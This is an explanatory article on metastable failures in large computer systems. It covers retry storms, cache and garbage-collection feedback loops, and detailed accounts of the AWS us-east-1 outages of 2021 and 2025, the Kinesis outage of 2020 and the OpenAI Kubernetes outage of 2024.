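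If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Queries then take so long that the web servers stop waiting and never store the answers in the cache. The cache therefore stays empty, and the database stays overloaded.

To stay in the stable state, the operator would have to limit traffic to 300 requests a second or buy ten times as much database capacity, 90% of which would sit idle on a normal day. With a cache that answers 99% of requests, the operator would need a hundred times as much capacity.

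Operators can also put a system into the vulnerable state unintentionally. Google distinguishes a latency cache, which only makes a service faster, from a capacity cache, which the service needs to carry its load. Engineers sometimes add a cache for speed and later find that the service can't run without it.

Retries create a similar temptation. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the error rate engineers see from day to day, so a team that reviews it every week will think the system is improving. But the same retries can turn a small outage into a retry storm. He sees the same problem in the shortage of masks early in the Covid pandemic, when supply chains had little spare capacity.

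### A retry storm in numbers

In a simple example, a database can complete 300 requests a second and users send 280. A client that gets no answer within one second retries once and then gives up. The database has a single queue and processes requests in order of arrival, including those whose clients have stopped waiting.

Now suppose the database pauses for two seconds. By the time it resumes, 560 new requests and 280 retries have arrived. A request that joins this queue of 840 waits 2.8 seconds, so its client times out and sends a retry. From then on, 280 new requests and 280 retries arrive every second. The database completes only 300 of these 560 requests, so the queue grows by 260 a second. Every answer arrives after its client has timed out, so goodput is zero.

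Reducing demand a little won't help, because every user request still becomes two, and the queue shrinks only when demand falls below 150 a second, the stable threshold. Operators would have to turn away almost half of their users from a database that can normally serve all of them. After one minute of overload, the queue holds more than 15,000 requests, which would take about 13 minutes to clear at a demand of 140 a second, but less than a minute if operators blocked all traffic. This helps explain why engineers so often end these failures by restarting the system, which empties the queue at once.

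The result is completely different if the database rejects excess requests immediately and at no cost. Suppose the load has already reached 560 a second. The database completes 300 requests and rejects the other 260, or 46%. If 46% of the 280 first attempts fail, they produce 130 retries, so the next load is 410. The same calculation gives the later rounds:

| Round | Load | Share rejected | Retries in the next round |
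|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 46% | 130 |
| 2 | 410 | 27% | 75 |
| 3 | 355 | 16% | 43 |
| 4 | 323 | 7% | 20 |
| 5 | 300 | almost none | almost none |

After that, the load returns to 280 requests a second and the system recovers, although the clients still follow the same retry rule. The database now spends all its capacity on requests whose clients are still waiting. It can complete 300 of these a second and users send only 280 new ones, so the overload can't last. Wasted work, meaning the capacity the database spends on requests that can no longer succeed, therefore sustains the retry storm.

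In practice, rejecting a request always takes some work, because the server has to receive it and send a reply. Google notes that an overload may continue after demand falls, depending on how much work it takes to return a failure. In this example, the system recovers only if a rejection takes less than about 41% of the work of a completed request. It recovers at 10%, but at 50% the load settles at about 512 requests a second, and the database completes only 88 of them and uses the rest of its capacity on rejections.

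### Retries at several layers

A request often passes through several programs before it reaches a database. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, which calls an account service, which calls a storage service, which queries the database. Each of these four callers makes up to three attempts. If every query fails, the storage service tries three times for each call it receives. The account service makes three such calls, which produces nine queries, and the web server raises this to 27. With the app's own three attempts, one tap on the screen causes

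3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

database queries. Amazon Builders' Library gives the figure for five layers, which is 243, and Google's example of four attempts at each of three layers produces 64.

This multiplication is easy to overlook because it almost disappears when failures are less common. If half of all queries failed independently at random, the storage service's retries would hide most of the failures from the programs above it, and one tap would cause about two queries on average. The number approaches 81 only when nearly every query fails, as happens in an overload. At 81 queries per tap, a database with a capacity of 300 queries a second would have a stable threshold of fewer than four taps a second.

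Amazon usually retries at only one layer of the stack, which would limit the increase here to a factor of three. The choice of layer involves a trade-off, since a retry from the top repeats work that the layers in between have already done. Amazon also limits each client's retries with a token bucket, which lets the client retry freely until its tokens run out and then only at a fixed rate. AWS added this limit to its standard client libraries in 2016.

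### Garbage collection at Twitter

Effects other than retries can also sustain an overload. Members of Huang's team who worked at Twitter used its internal data to study a failure in which garbage collection slowed the servers. Garbage collection is the process by which a program finds and frees memory it no longer needs.

The failure happened in one of Twitter's core services, which engineers had run and tuned for several years. On a busy day they put it through a routine test at peak load. The load peaked after about 48 minutes, and the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators started to reduce the load at 83 minutes and cut it again at 106. Soon after that, the load was more than 20% lower than it had been at 40 minutes, before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer, garbage collection was taking more time, and the success rate was still falling. It stayed below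 Twitter's target until operators restarted the service.

Huang and colleagues explain the loop as follows:

1. A surge of load lengthens the queue.
2. Every waiting request occupies memory, so the garbage collector has more to examine.
3. Garbage collection uses processor time that the service needs for requests.
4. Requests take longer to complete, which makes the queue longer still.

Google's engineers call the same loop the "GC death spiral". At Twitter it set off internal alerts but was far from causing a public outage. Similar incidents happened many times, and engineers responded by speeding up other services, changing the memory settings or adding servers. Each measure made the service less vulnerable but did not remove the loop.

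The first evidence for the loop was correlational. On three normal days, longer queues went with more garbage collection, even at similar load, and more garbage collection went with slower responses. These correlations suggested a loop but couldn't establish which caused which, so the researchers built a small version of the system.

### Reproducing the failures

The small version was a Java program that handled jobs using about a megabyte of memory each. When the researchers raised the request rate and then lowered it, the queue stayed long and garbage collection stayed slow. They also froze the program for various lengths of time. At high request rates even a short freeze could cause a lasting failure, while at low rates the program usually recovered. Raising its memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes let it survive longer freezes and higher request rates, but it could still fail.

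A second experiment tested retries. The researchers ran three copies of MongoDB, a widely used database, and sent it about 6,200 write requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The trigger was a temporary cut in the main copy's processor time.

| Processor time removed | Length of the cut | Requests a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
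| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | no recovery in a 500-second run |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, clients sent up to about 20,000 requests a second, three times the normal load, and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 requests a second. A disruption one second shorter, or two percentage points more processor time, would have prevented this. The exact numbers apply only to this set-up, which the researchers deliberately ran in the vulnerable state, but the experiment helps explain why a system can survive many similar shocks and then fail after one that looks no worse.

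The third experiment reproduced the cache failure with a web server, a MySQL database and a cache. At low request rates, the system recovered even after losing the entire cache. At higher rates, a smaller loss was enough to cause a lasting failure. Doubling the timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable, because more answers arrived in time for the web server to store them, but failed requests took longer to detect.

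A system with a cache hit rate of about 95% recovered more easily than one at 80% under the same load, because a few very popular items accounted for most of the requests and the cache could reload them quickly. But the system with the higher hit rate could also carry much more traffic, so it was vulnerable over a wider range of loads.

The researchers counted any cache failure that lasted an hour as metastable, though they expected the cache to refill eventually if even a few answers arrived in time. In practice, therefore, "permanent" overload means overload that lasts longer than an operator can accept.

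### Repairs that strengthen the loop

Engineers who misread a metastable failure can make the next one worse. In 2014, Amazon's SimpleDB database failed after a power loss. Its storage servers had to check in regularly with a locking service. When that service became overloaded, the servers timed out and retried, which added to the load. After several failed attempts, they took themselves out of service.

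According to Huang and colleagues, the engineers blamed the poor recovery on the servers giving up too soon, and decided that the servers should keep retrying. This would have kept them running through a short interruption, but it also removed a limit on the feedback loop. About a year later, Amazon's DynamoDB database had a similar failure, in which storage servers kept retrying and greatly increased the load.

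After a retry storm in 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging for failed requests so that they could understand the next one. During the next storm, the logging made every failed request take more work, which added to the overload.

### Stabilizing parts in a destabilizing cycle

Under the earlier framework, engineers look for amplified load or degraded capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that these are symptoms of metastable failures, and that the framework does not explain what makes the failures possible. Their 2026 account starts from what each component does to restore its own normal condition.

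They give each component a potential, a number that measures how far the component is from that condition. The potential is zero when the component meets the condition, and the component's own actions never increase it. In their model of a retry storm, a server can process 35 requests per time step and users send 30. Client software passes these requests on and repeats any unanswered one every four steps. The server's potential is the number of requests in its queue beyond 35. The client software's potential is the number of unanswered requests beyond a normal level.

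The server's queue will empty if fewer than 35 requests and retries arrive per step, and the client software's list of unanswered requests will empty if it receives more useful answers than there are new requests. After a long surge, neither condition is met. The client software sends retries, which lengthen the server's queue. The server works through its queue in order, but many of its answers are to retries of requests it has already answered, so the client software's list doesn't shrink.

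Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of cycle a metastable fault. They define it as a cycle in which each component has some action that can raise the next component's potential, or fail to lower it when it is above zero. They prove that a metastable failure can't happen without such a fault, assuming that each component has a suitable potential and that simultaneous actions have the same effect as if they had happened one after another in some order.

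A system can contain a metastable fault for years without failing, because its components can also help each other recover. Whether they do depends on scheduling, meaning everything that affects the order of events, including queues, timers and the operating system. In the retry storm, the server takes everything in order of arrival, so old retries delay new requests, and the destabilizing actions outweigh those that help the system recover.

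Changing the order can therefore end the failure without turning users away. The server could keep new requests and retries in separate queues and process the new requests first. In the earlier example, the database can handle 300 requests a second, so it would process all 280 new ones and use the remaining capacity of 20 a second to reduce the backlog. About 13 seconds after the two-second pause, new requests would again be answered in time, and clients would stop sending retries. Exponential backoff also works in the model, by delaying retries until the server has caught up, but it makes some clients wait longer.

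The database in the example always had enough capacity for its 280 users, and it failed because it did the work in the wrong order. That suggests prioritizing work rather than shedding load, the usual response, which treats a retry storm as a shortage of capacity. Bronson and colleagues had already proposed prioritizing in 2021, and Brooker objected that many systems have no clear order of priority, or only one that the business would not accept. Distinguishing retries from new requests is easier, but the server still needs some way to recognize a retry.

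### A failure that showed up as oscillation

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also argue that the earlier framework leaves out failures that don't appear as steady overload. Their main example comes from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent it a heartbeat, a short message showing that the server was working. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

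After several servers crashed, the number of active servers began to swing up and down, and it continued to do so after the crashed ones had recovered:

1. The remaining servers had to take on more work and became overloaded.
2. The manager ordered idle servers to wake up, which took some time.
3. In the meantime, the overloaded servers were too busy to send heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep, which took effect almost at once.
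4. When the new servers became active, there were again too few to share the work, so they became overloaded and missed their own heartbeats.

The researchers designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start. The delay has to exceed the time a server needs to wake up plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. They proved in a model that this version always settles down after a temporary series of crashes, assuming for simplicity that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. They did not test it on the platform itself.

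The case only partly supports their criticism. The servers were overloaded, so Huang and colleagues' framework could describe the loop as one that keeps capacity low. But an engineer who looked only for persistently low goodput might not recognize the oscillation as a metastable failure, and the scheduling account leads more directly to the solution.

Sometimes engineers can remove the fault. In the cache example, Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the web server exempt a random subset of its pending database requests from timeouts. Some answers would then always reach the cache, so it would gradually refill. Other faults are very hard to find in advance. In one incident they cite, a broken air conditioner caused a server to overheat, and a temperature-control program put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which made it overheat again.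 Few load balancer designers would have thought to model temperature.

### How new is the idea?

Brooker welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but wrote that it "overstates its case for novelty". He argued that such problems were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research, and that AWS had worked on them for a decade, mostly under other names. He had already described part of the problem as bistability, meaning that a system can remain in either of two conditions. The database in which rejecting a request takes half as much work as completing one is a simple example. Its load can stay at 280 or at about 512, with a tipping point at about 328.

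Brooker thinks computer scientists were slow to see the pattern because their training is based on algorithms and discrete mathematics. He suggests that training based on the mathematics of control and dynamical systems would make it much easier for them to avoid building systems that fail this way.

Network engineers had described a metastable failure decades earlier. RFC 896, *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984), explains how computers on a congested network can end up sending every packet several times, which reduces throughput to a small fraction of normal. It calls this condition "stable" and reports that engineers had produced it experimentally.

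Huang and colleagues accept that the phenomenon isn't new, and credit Bronson and colleagues only with recognizing that failures known as retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion had the same structure. Brooker's objection doesn't weaken that claim, and he too recommended the paper to anyone who builds large systems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have since added another early case, the routers that Floyd and Jacobson studied, which could stay synchronized for months after a single power cut.

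## The AWS us-east-1 outages of 2021 and 2025

AWS divides its cloud into 38 regions, each with its own data centers. The largest is us-east-1, in Northern Virginia, and when it fails, thousands of websites and apps around the world fail too. AWS publishes a summary after each of its most serious failures. At least 11 of the 18 summaries it lists from 2011 to 2025 concern Northern Virginia, including those for the outages of 7 December 2021 and 19–20 October 2025. Each of these two outages began when unusual conditions exposed a dormant defect, and overload then made recovery much harder.

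### The surge of 7 December 2021

AWS runs most of its services, and all its customers' applications, on a main network. A separate internal network hosts services that the others depend on, including monitoring, authorization and internal DNS (the Domain Name System, which translates names into the numerical addresses that machines use). Traffic between the two passes through a set of networking devices.

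At 7:30 AM Pacific time, according to AWS (2021), an automated process began to scale the capacity of a service on the main network. Many clients on the internal network unexpectedly responded by opening a surge of connections. The devices between the networks couldn't keep up, so requests slowed or failed. Clients then retried, which added to the congestion.

The clients' backoff code should have contained the retry storm, but a "latent issue" kept them from backing off enough. AWS describes the code as well tested, and it had run in production for many years without showing the problem. Many clients presumably shared the defect.

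Operators lost their real-time monitoring data almost at once, because monitoring depended on the congested network. They noticed a rise in internal DNS errors in the logs and moved the DNS traffic to other paths. By 9:28 AM the DNS errors had stopped and several services had improved, but the devices were still congested. Over the next few hours the operators isolated the largest sources of traffic, switched off some heavy services and added network capacity. This went slowly, partly because the tools for deploying changes also ran on the internal network, and partly because the operators were taking care not to break the many customer applications that still worked. Congestion had eased considerably by 1:34 PM and was gone by 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after it began.

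Customers' existing servers kept running throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 2:40 PM. The disruption reached Disney's amusement parks, Netflix, robot vacuums and the sale of Adele tickets, as Soper and Gillum (2021) reported in *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage*. Some AWS services took longer to recover. Many of the servers behind API Gateway, which passes requests to customers' programs, needed replacing. The automatic process that normally replaces them had to wait until AWS could start new servers again, so API Gateway largely recovered only at 4:37 PM.

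AWS switched off the scaling process, promised to fix the backoff code within two weeks, and changed the network's configuration to protect the devices from similar congestion.

AWS describes only the 2025 defect as a race condition, although people often cite the 2021 and 2025 outages together as examples of one. AWS did not explain the "latent issue" of 2021, which may or may not have involved timing. It also did not report how long the first surge would have lasted without retries, so it is unclear how much of the seven hours was a metastable failure.

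### Race conditions and stale checks

A race condition is a defect in which the result depends on the order or timing of concurrent actions. For example, two booking programs might each check that a flight's last seat is free before selling it. If both check before either sells, the airline sells the seat twice. Both checks were correct at the time, but the second sale relied on a stale, or out-of-date, answer.

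Such a defect can go unnoticed for years when the gap between checking and acting is only a few milliseconds. It becomes dangerous when the gap grows much longer, as it did in October 2025.

### How DynamoDB kept its addresses up to date

DynamoDB is a database service that customers use and many of AWS's own services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS and receives the address of one of several hundred load balancers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) puts the number of DNS records in each region in the hundreds of thousands. These records change constantly as AWS adds capacity or machines fail, so AWS automated the updates.

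One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS ran three identical Enactors independently, each in a different Availability Zone (a separate group of data centers within the region), so that at least one would always be working.

Each of the three Enactors picked up the latest plan and checked once that it was newer than the plan applied before it. It then updated DynamoDB's endpoints, the names under which customers reach the service, one by one. Finally, it deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.

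Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described how Enactors updated endpoints in a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor had to obtain a lock before updating an endpoint, and only one could hold the lock at a time. An Enactor that failed to get it waited and tried again. The one that held it built a complete new set of records for the plan, then changed the single top record, which pointed to the plan in force. The old records stayed in place for a while so that operators could undo a bad change by pointing the top record back at them.

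### The race of 19 October 2025

On the evening of 19 October, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. The three Enactors would normally fail about equally often. Howard called this run of failures very unusual but did not explain it further. After each failure the Enactor had to wait again, while the Planner kept producing new plans and the other Enactors applied them.

The table uses Howard's invented plan numbers and follows the sequence in AWS's summary.

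| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the last plan applied, and it is | Works normally | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Keeps failing to get the lock, and waits | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and writes plan 110 | Starts its clean-up | 110 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |
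| 5 | Cannot apply new plans | Cannot apply new plans | None |

The check in step 1 was correct when it ran but out of date by step 3, and the delayed Enactor did not repeat it. The clean-up then deleted the plan that was directing all the traffic. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's main hostname in us-east-1 got a valid reply with no IP addresses in it.

A new plan should have repaired this within moments, but every new plan failed. When an Enactor applied a plan, it also had to point a rollback record at the previous plan. The two changes were a transaction, so either both happened or neither did. There was now no previous plan to point to, and the code could not handle that. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

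### Why each step seemed reasonable

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on his blog Surfing Complexity (2025), counts five mechanisms in this chain that were meant to improve reliability: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Each guarded against a real danger. For example, the failure of one zone could have stopped all updates if there had been only one Enactor, and old records might eventually have reached Route 53's limit without the clean-up.

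Checking only once was reasonable too, because an Enactor usually got through all the endpoints quickly. AWS had considered what would happen if an older plan overwrote a newer one. The addresses in a slightly old plan still work, and the next plan soon replaces it. For the same reason, the clean-up left recent plans alone and deleted only those so old that nobody expected an Enactor to be using them. Either rule would have been harmless without the other, because the harm came only if an old plan returned to force and was then deleted.

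The Enactors all ran the same code, and the failure started when one fell far behind the others, partly because of backoff. In thundering herds and synchronized routers, by contrast, copies did harm by acting at the same time. Making copies wait for different lengths of time protects a shared resource, but a copy that has waited too long may act on outdated information.

### What would have broken the chain

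The simplest change would have been to check the plan again while holding the endpoint's lock, which in the actual system covered the write but not the check. No other Enactor could update the endpoint while it was locked, so the result of this check could not go stale unless the lock expired. The delayed Enactor would have found plan 145 in force and discarded plan 110.

Another change would have been to forbid the deletion of an active plan. The check for which plan is active and the deletion of old plans would have to form a single step that no other Enactor could interrupt. Otherwise, the clean-up might find plan 145 in force, and the delayed Enactor might then put plan 110 in force just before the clean-up deleted it.

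In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modeled a simplified version of the system in Spin, a program that tries every possible order of events and checks whether any of them breaks a given rule. The rule was that the active plan must never be deleted. With two Enactors, Spin found a violation. The faster Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2, but left plan 3 because it was recent. The slower one then applied plan 3, which the faster one deleted when it resumed its clean-up. The failure disappeared when Younas made the critical steps uninterruptible.

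Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, reached the same result by starting with a model in which no race was possible, because each Enactor received, applied and cleaned up plans in one uninterruptible action. The race appeared when he split that action into three. He and Younas worked from AWS's published account, so their models show that the design AWS described could fail this way but can't confirm the details of the actual code.

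Demirbas thinks AWS split the work to improve performance, since an uninterruptible action makes the other Enactors wait. Howard said instead that the team cared little about speed here, because it needed only one Enactor to make progress. He said the team could have used a single lock for all the endpoints, but thought this would further complicate an already complicated system.

### Why AWS did not find the defect sooner

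Ordinary tests are bad at finding race conditions. Howard said that a test of this code might run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure. If the test did fail once, an engineer might assume it was a glitch, run it again and see it pass. Large services give rare coincidences many chances to happen. If each of AWS's 38 regions applied one plan a minute, they would apply about 20 million a year, and a coincidence with odds of one in 20 million would occur about once a year.

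AWS uses mathematical models to check many parts of DynamoDB but had none for this system. It built one after the outage and found that the original design was correct. Small differences between the design and the code had later introduced the race. A model made at the design stage would therefore have missed it unless engineers had kept comparing the model with the code as the code changed. They eventually made this comparison using Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, which found the differences that had led to the race, along with others that were only simplifications in the model.

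### Finding the fault and repairing it by hand

By coincidence, part of the region's network began to lose packets in the same minute that DynamoDB failed. AWS engineer Gavin McCullagh described the response to the journalist Gergely Orosz in *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025). An automated diagnostic tool pointed to the network, which seemed plausible because a network fault can make a database unreachable. The responders focused on the network until 12:26 AM, when they realized something bigger was wrong.

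The team responsible for the Enactors received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the others. They also had to work with plans identified by long random strings, which are hard for tired people to tell apart at night. By 12:38 they knew that DynamoDB's DNS records were the problem.

AWS's engineers had never repaired the DNS records by hand because the automation had always done it, and many of their emergency tools relied on a working Enactor. At 1:15 they forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network, which brought back several services. They restored the public records at 2:25, but some customers waited until 2:40 because DNS servers had stored the empty answer and kept returning it.

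*The Register*, a technology news site, blamed the outage on the departure of experienced staff. McCullagh disputed this. Five of the engineers who had built the Enactor about three years earlier joined the call that night. McCullagh works for AWS and helped run the response, so he is not a neutral witness, but AWS's published account is also enough to explain the outage without any loss of expertise.

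### The collapse of the server leases

With DynamoDB back, the outage had lasted a little over two and a half hours. It went on for almost twelve more.

| Phase | Pacific time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB has no addresses | 11:48 PM – 2:25 AM | 2 h 37 min |
| AWS cannot renew its server leases | 2:25 – 5:28 AM | 3 h 3 min |
| Backlog of network settings | 5:28 – 10:36 AM | 5 h 8 min |
| Load balancers lose working capacity | 5:30 – 9:36 AM | 4 h 6 min |
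| Engineers remove the last limits on requests | 11:23 AM – 1:50 PM | 2 h 27 min |

The first of these later failures was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager oversees the physical machines that host these servers and holds a lease on each one. To keep a lease, it has to complete a check every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the leases gradually ran out.

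Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, but AWS does not start new ones on a machine without a lease. AWS told customers who requested a server that there was insufficient capacity, although the machines were working.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25, the managers tried to set up leases for a very large number of machines at once. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

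AWS has not published the numbers, but an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose a manager has to set up leases for 10,000 machines. It can process 1,000 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. In the first five minutes it sets up 5,000 leases. The other 5,000 attempts then expire, and a new attempt for each of those machines joins the back of the queue. If the manager doesn't discard expired attempts, it spends the next five minutes on them, and by the time it gets to the new ones, they have expired too. From then on it works at full speed but sets up no leases. It could have completed every attempt if they had arrived in batches of 4,000.

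The collapse fits the pattern of a metastable failure. Aleksey Charapko, who studies such failures, said he would not be surprised if they were at least partly responsible (Payette 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*).

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures before one worked. At 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart selected managers, which emptied the queues. All the machines had leases again by 5:28 AM.

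### Missing network settings and flapping health checks

New servers could now start, but many couldn't communicate. Another program, Network Manager, sends each new server the network settings it needs. The lease collapse had delayed many of these settings updates, and they all became due at once. By 6:21 AM Network Manager was falling behind, and it didn't return to normal until 10:36.

The delay caused trouble in Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads traffic across customers' servers. A separate system checks the health of the load balancers and the servers behind them, and takes out of service any that fail. It did its job correctly but with misleading information:

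1. The health-check system brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived.
2. Some checks failed because of the missing settings, although the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy.
3. The system removed the healthy machines from DNS. The next check often succeeded, so it put them back, and then removed them again when another check failed. Engineers call this flapping.
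4. All this switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed the checks further.
5. The delays set off an automatic safeguard that moves traffic out of a failing zone, and this took more working capacity out of service.

Some applications had too few machines left for their traffic. The loop resembles the one on the gaming platform, where a manager put overloaded servers to sleep because their heartbeats were late. AWS noticed the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, its engineers turned off the automatic safeguard, which brought all the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

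Other automatic systems failed in similar ways. After health checks failed, automation terminated servers used by Lambda, which runs small programs for customers, when replacements were hard to get. Redshift, a database for analyzing large amounts of data, tried to replace machines whose security credentials had expired but couldn't start new ones. As a result, some customers' databases remained unavailable until 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

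Outside AWS, the outage affected Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop. Orosz's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that British taxpayers couldn't reach the tax authority's website and that one brand of internet-connected mattress became practically useless.

### What AWS changed

DNS got much of the blame, but InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the software engineer Yan Cui, who called the DNS failure the first symptom and the race condition the root cause. Howard agreed that Route 53 had worked normally throughout. The race condition explains why DynamoDB failed but not why the leases collapsed. A long interruption to DynamoDB with a different cause could also have made them collapse.

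AWS first switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, which kept the existing addresses from changing. Nobody yet knew exactly how the race condition worked, and it might have hit any other region. The engineers had a tested fix by 22 October. By 28 October they had installed it everywhere and the automation was running again.

AWS promised three changes to address the later stages of the outage. It would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, supplement its existing large-scale tests with tests of how DropletWorkflow Manager recovers, and make the systems that send out network settings accept less new work as their queues grow.

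Howard also described a longer-term plan to divide DynamoDB within each region into separate cells, each with its own DNS name and its own system for managing that name. A bad update would then affect one cell instead of the whole region. In October 2025, the division was already under way in other parts of DynamoDB, but not in DNS management. The plan also requires customers to update the software they use to connect.

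## Failures spread by scaling and automatic repair

Adding machines and moving work away from broken ones usually keep a fleet running. But adding machines can push every copy of the software past a limit at once, and moving work can overload the copies that receive it.

### Costs that grow faster than the fleet

In the earlier example of a thousand web servers, each new server takes some of the visitors and so lightens the load on the others. This may stop being true if the servers also have to communicate with one another. Suppose each server keeps one link open to every other server. With n servers, each needs n − 1 links, so the whole fleet needs

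n(n − 1)

links, counting the link from A to B separately from the link from B to A. Ten servers need 90 links, 100 need 9,900 and 1,000 need 999,000.

If each link takes up 0.01% of a server's capacity, the fleet can do as much useful work as

n × (1 − 0.0001(n − 1))

servers without links. This reaches a maximum of about 2,500 when the fleet has 5,000 servers, and falls to zero at about 10,000. Beyond 5,000, every machine the operator adds reduces what the service can do.

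Engineers would probably notice such a gradual decline. They get much less warning of a fixed limit on the number of links per server, because the servers work normally until adding one more puts all of them over the limit.

### The Kinesis outage of November 2020

Amazon Kinesis is an AWS service that processes streams of data as they arrive. Its front-end fleet of many thousands of servers checks each request and routes it to the right back-end cluster. Each front-end server keeps a map of which cluster handles which part of the data. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), the servers built this map partly from messages they sent one another, and each ran a separate operating-system thread for every other server in the fleet.

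Between 2:44 and 3:47 AM Pacific time on 25 November 2020, AWS added a relatively small number of front-end servers. Existing servers could take up to an hour to learn of the new ones and start threads for them. The extra threads pushed every server past its operating system's thread limit. The servers could then no longer complete their maps, so they couldn't route requests. The first alarms came at 5:15.

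AWS did not publish the limit or the exact size of the fleet, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a fleet grows from 5,000 servers to 5,100, each server needs 5,099 of these threads instead of 4,999. A 2% increase in servers adds about a million threads across the fleet. If the limit is 5,050 threads per server, all 5,100 servers exceed it.

A test of one server could not have found this problem, because the number of threads depends on how many other servers are in the fleet. In that sense it was an interaction failure. But it hit the whole fleet at once, as a common-mode failure does, because every server had the same limit. If the limits had varied, a few servers would have failed first, which might have alerted engineers.

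The engineers suspected the new servers early on and began removing them as a precaution, but many of the errors seemed unrelated to the expansion. By 7:51 they knew that every likely cause would require restarting the whole fleet. Their leading theory, a shortage of memory, was wrong, and if they had acted on it they would have had to restart the fleet twice. They confirmed the real cause at 9:39.

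The restart took more than twelve hours. A newly started server builds its map with the same resources it uses to handle requests. If too many servers had come back at once, they would have been slow, and AWS's systems could have marked them unhealthy and removed them again. So the engineers added only a few hundred an hour, and Kinesis did not return to normal until 10:23 PM.

The outage also reached services that were meant to keep working without Kinesis. Cognito, which handles logins for customers' apps, sent its usage records to Kinesis and stored them locally when Kinesis was unavailable. After a long enough interruption, a bug in this local storage made Cognito's web servers stall, and people could not log in. AWS's support staff normally updated the public status page with a tool that relied on Cognito, so they had to use a less familiar manual one.

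AWS decided to use fewer, larger servers, so that each would need fewer threads, and to raise the thread limit after more testing. It also sped up its work to divide the front-end fleet into cells, as it had already done with the back end. If a fleet of 5,000 servers is divided into ten cells of 500, each server needs 499 threads instead of 4,999. The operator can then expand the service by adding cells, without any server running more threads than engineers have tested.

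### The OpenAI outage of December 2024

A fleet can also exceed a limit without growing, if a new program makes every machine perform an operation that takes more work in a larger fleet. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters under Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and keeps track of software on many machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the work for users.

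On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service across all its clusters to make its systems more reliable. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the configuration made every machine send the control plane requests that took more work to process in larger clusters. Larger clusters also had more machines sending these requests, so if the work per request is proportional to the size of the cluster, the total load grows with the square of that size. A cluster of 2,000 machines would then produce 400 times the load of a cluster of 100.

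Engineers had tried the monitoring service on a test cluster the day before and found nothing wrong, because it harmed only clusters above a certain size. They had also checked how much memory and processor time it would need in each cluster, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

The data plane could mostly run without the control plane, but services needed the control plane to find one another through DNS. Each machine cached recent DNS answers for about 20 minutes, so services kept working after the control planes had failed, while the installation continued to other clusters. Once the cached answers expired, the machines sent many more DNS requests, which added to the overload.

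Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13 PM Pacific time, and they identified the cause three minutes later, just as customers began to notice problems. But they could only remove the monitoring service through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They reduced the size of the clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface and added servers to the control planes until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because many services tried to download resources at the same time.

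### Slow servers that look dead

Automatic repair usually relies on a time limit, so it can mistake a busy server for a dead one, as the gaming platform's cluster manager did.

The mistake matters little when it affects one server. Suppose a fleet of 100 servers has enough work to fully occupy 80 of them, and some slow to half speed. A load balancer can give the slow servers less work or remove them. The table gives the fleet's capacity in each case, measured in full-speed servers.

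| Slow servers | Capacity if they stay | Capacity without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 99 |
| 10 | 95 | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 80 |
| 30 | 85 | 70 |

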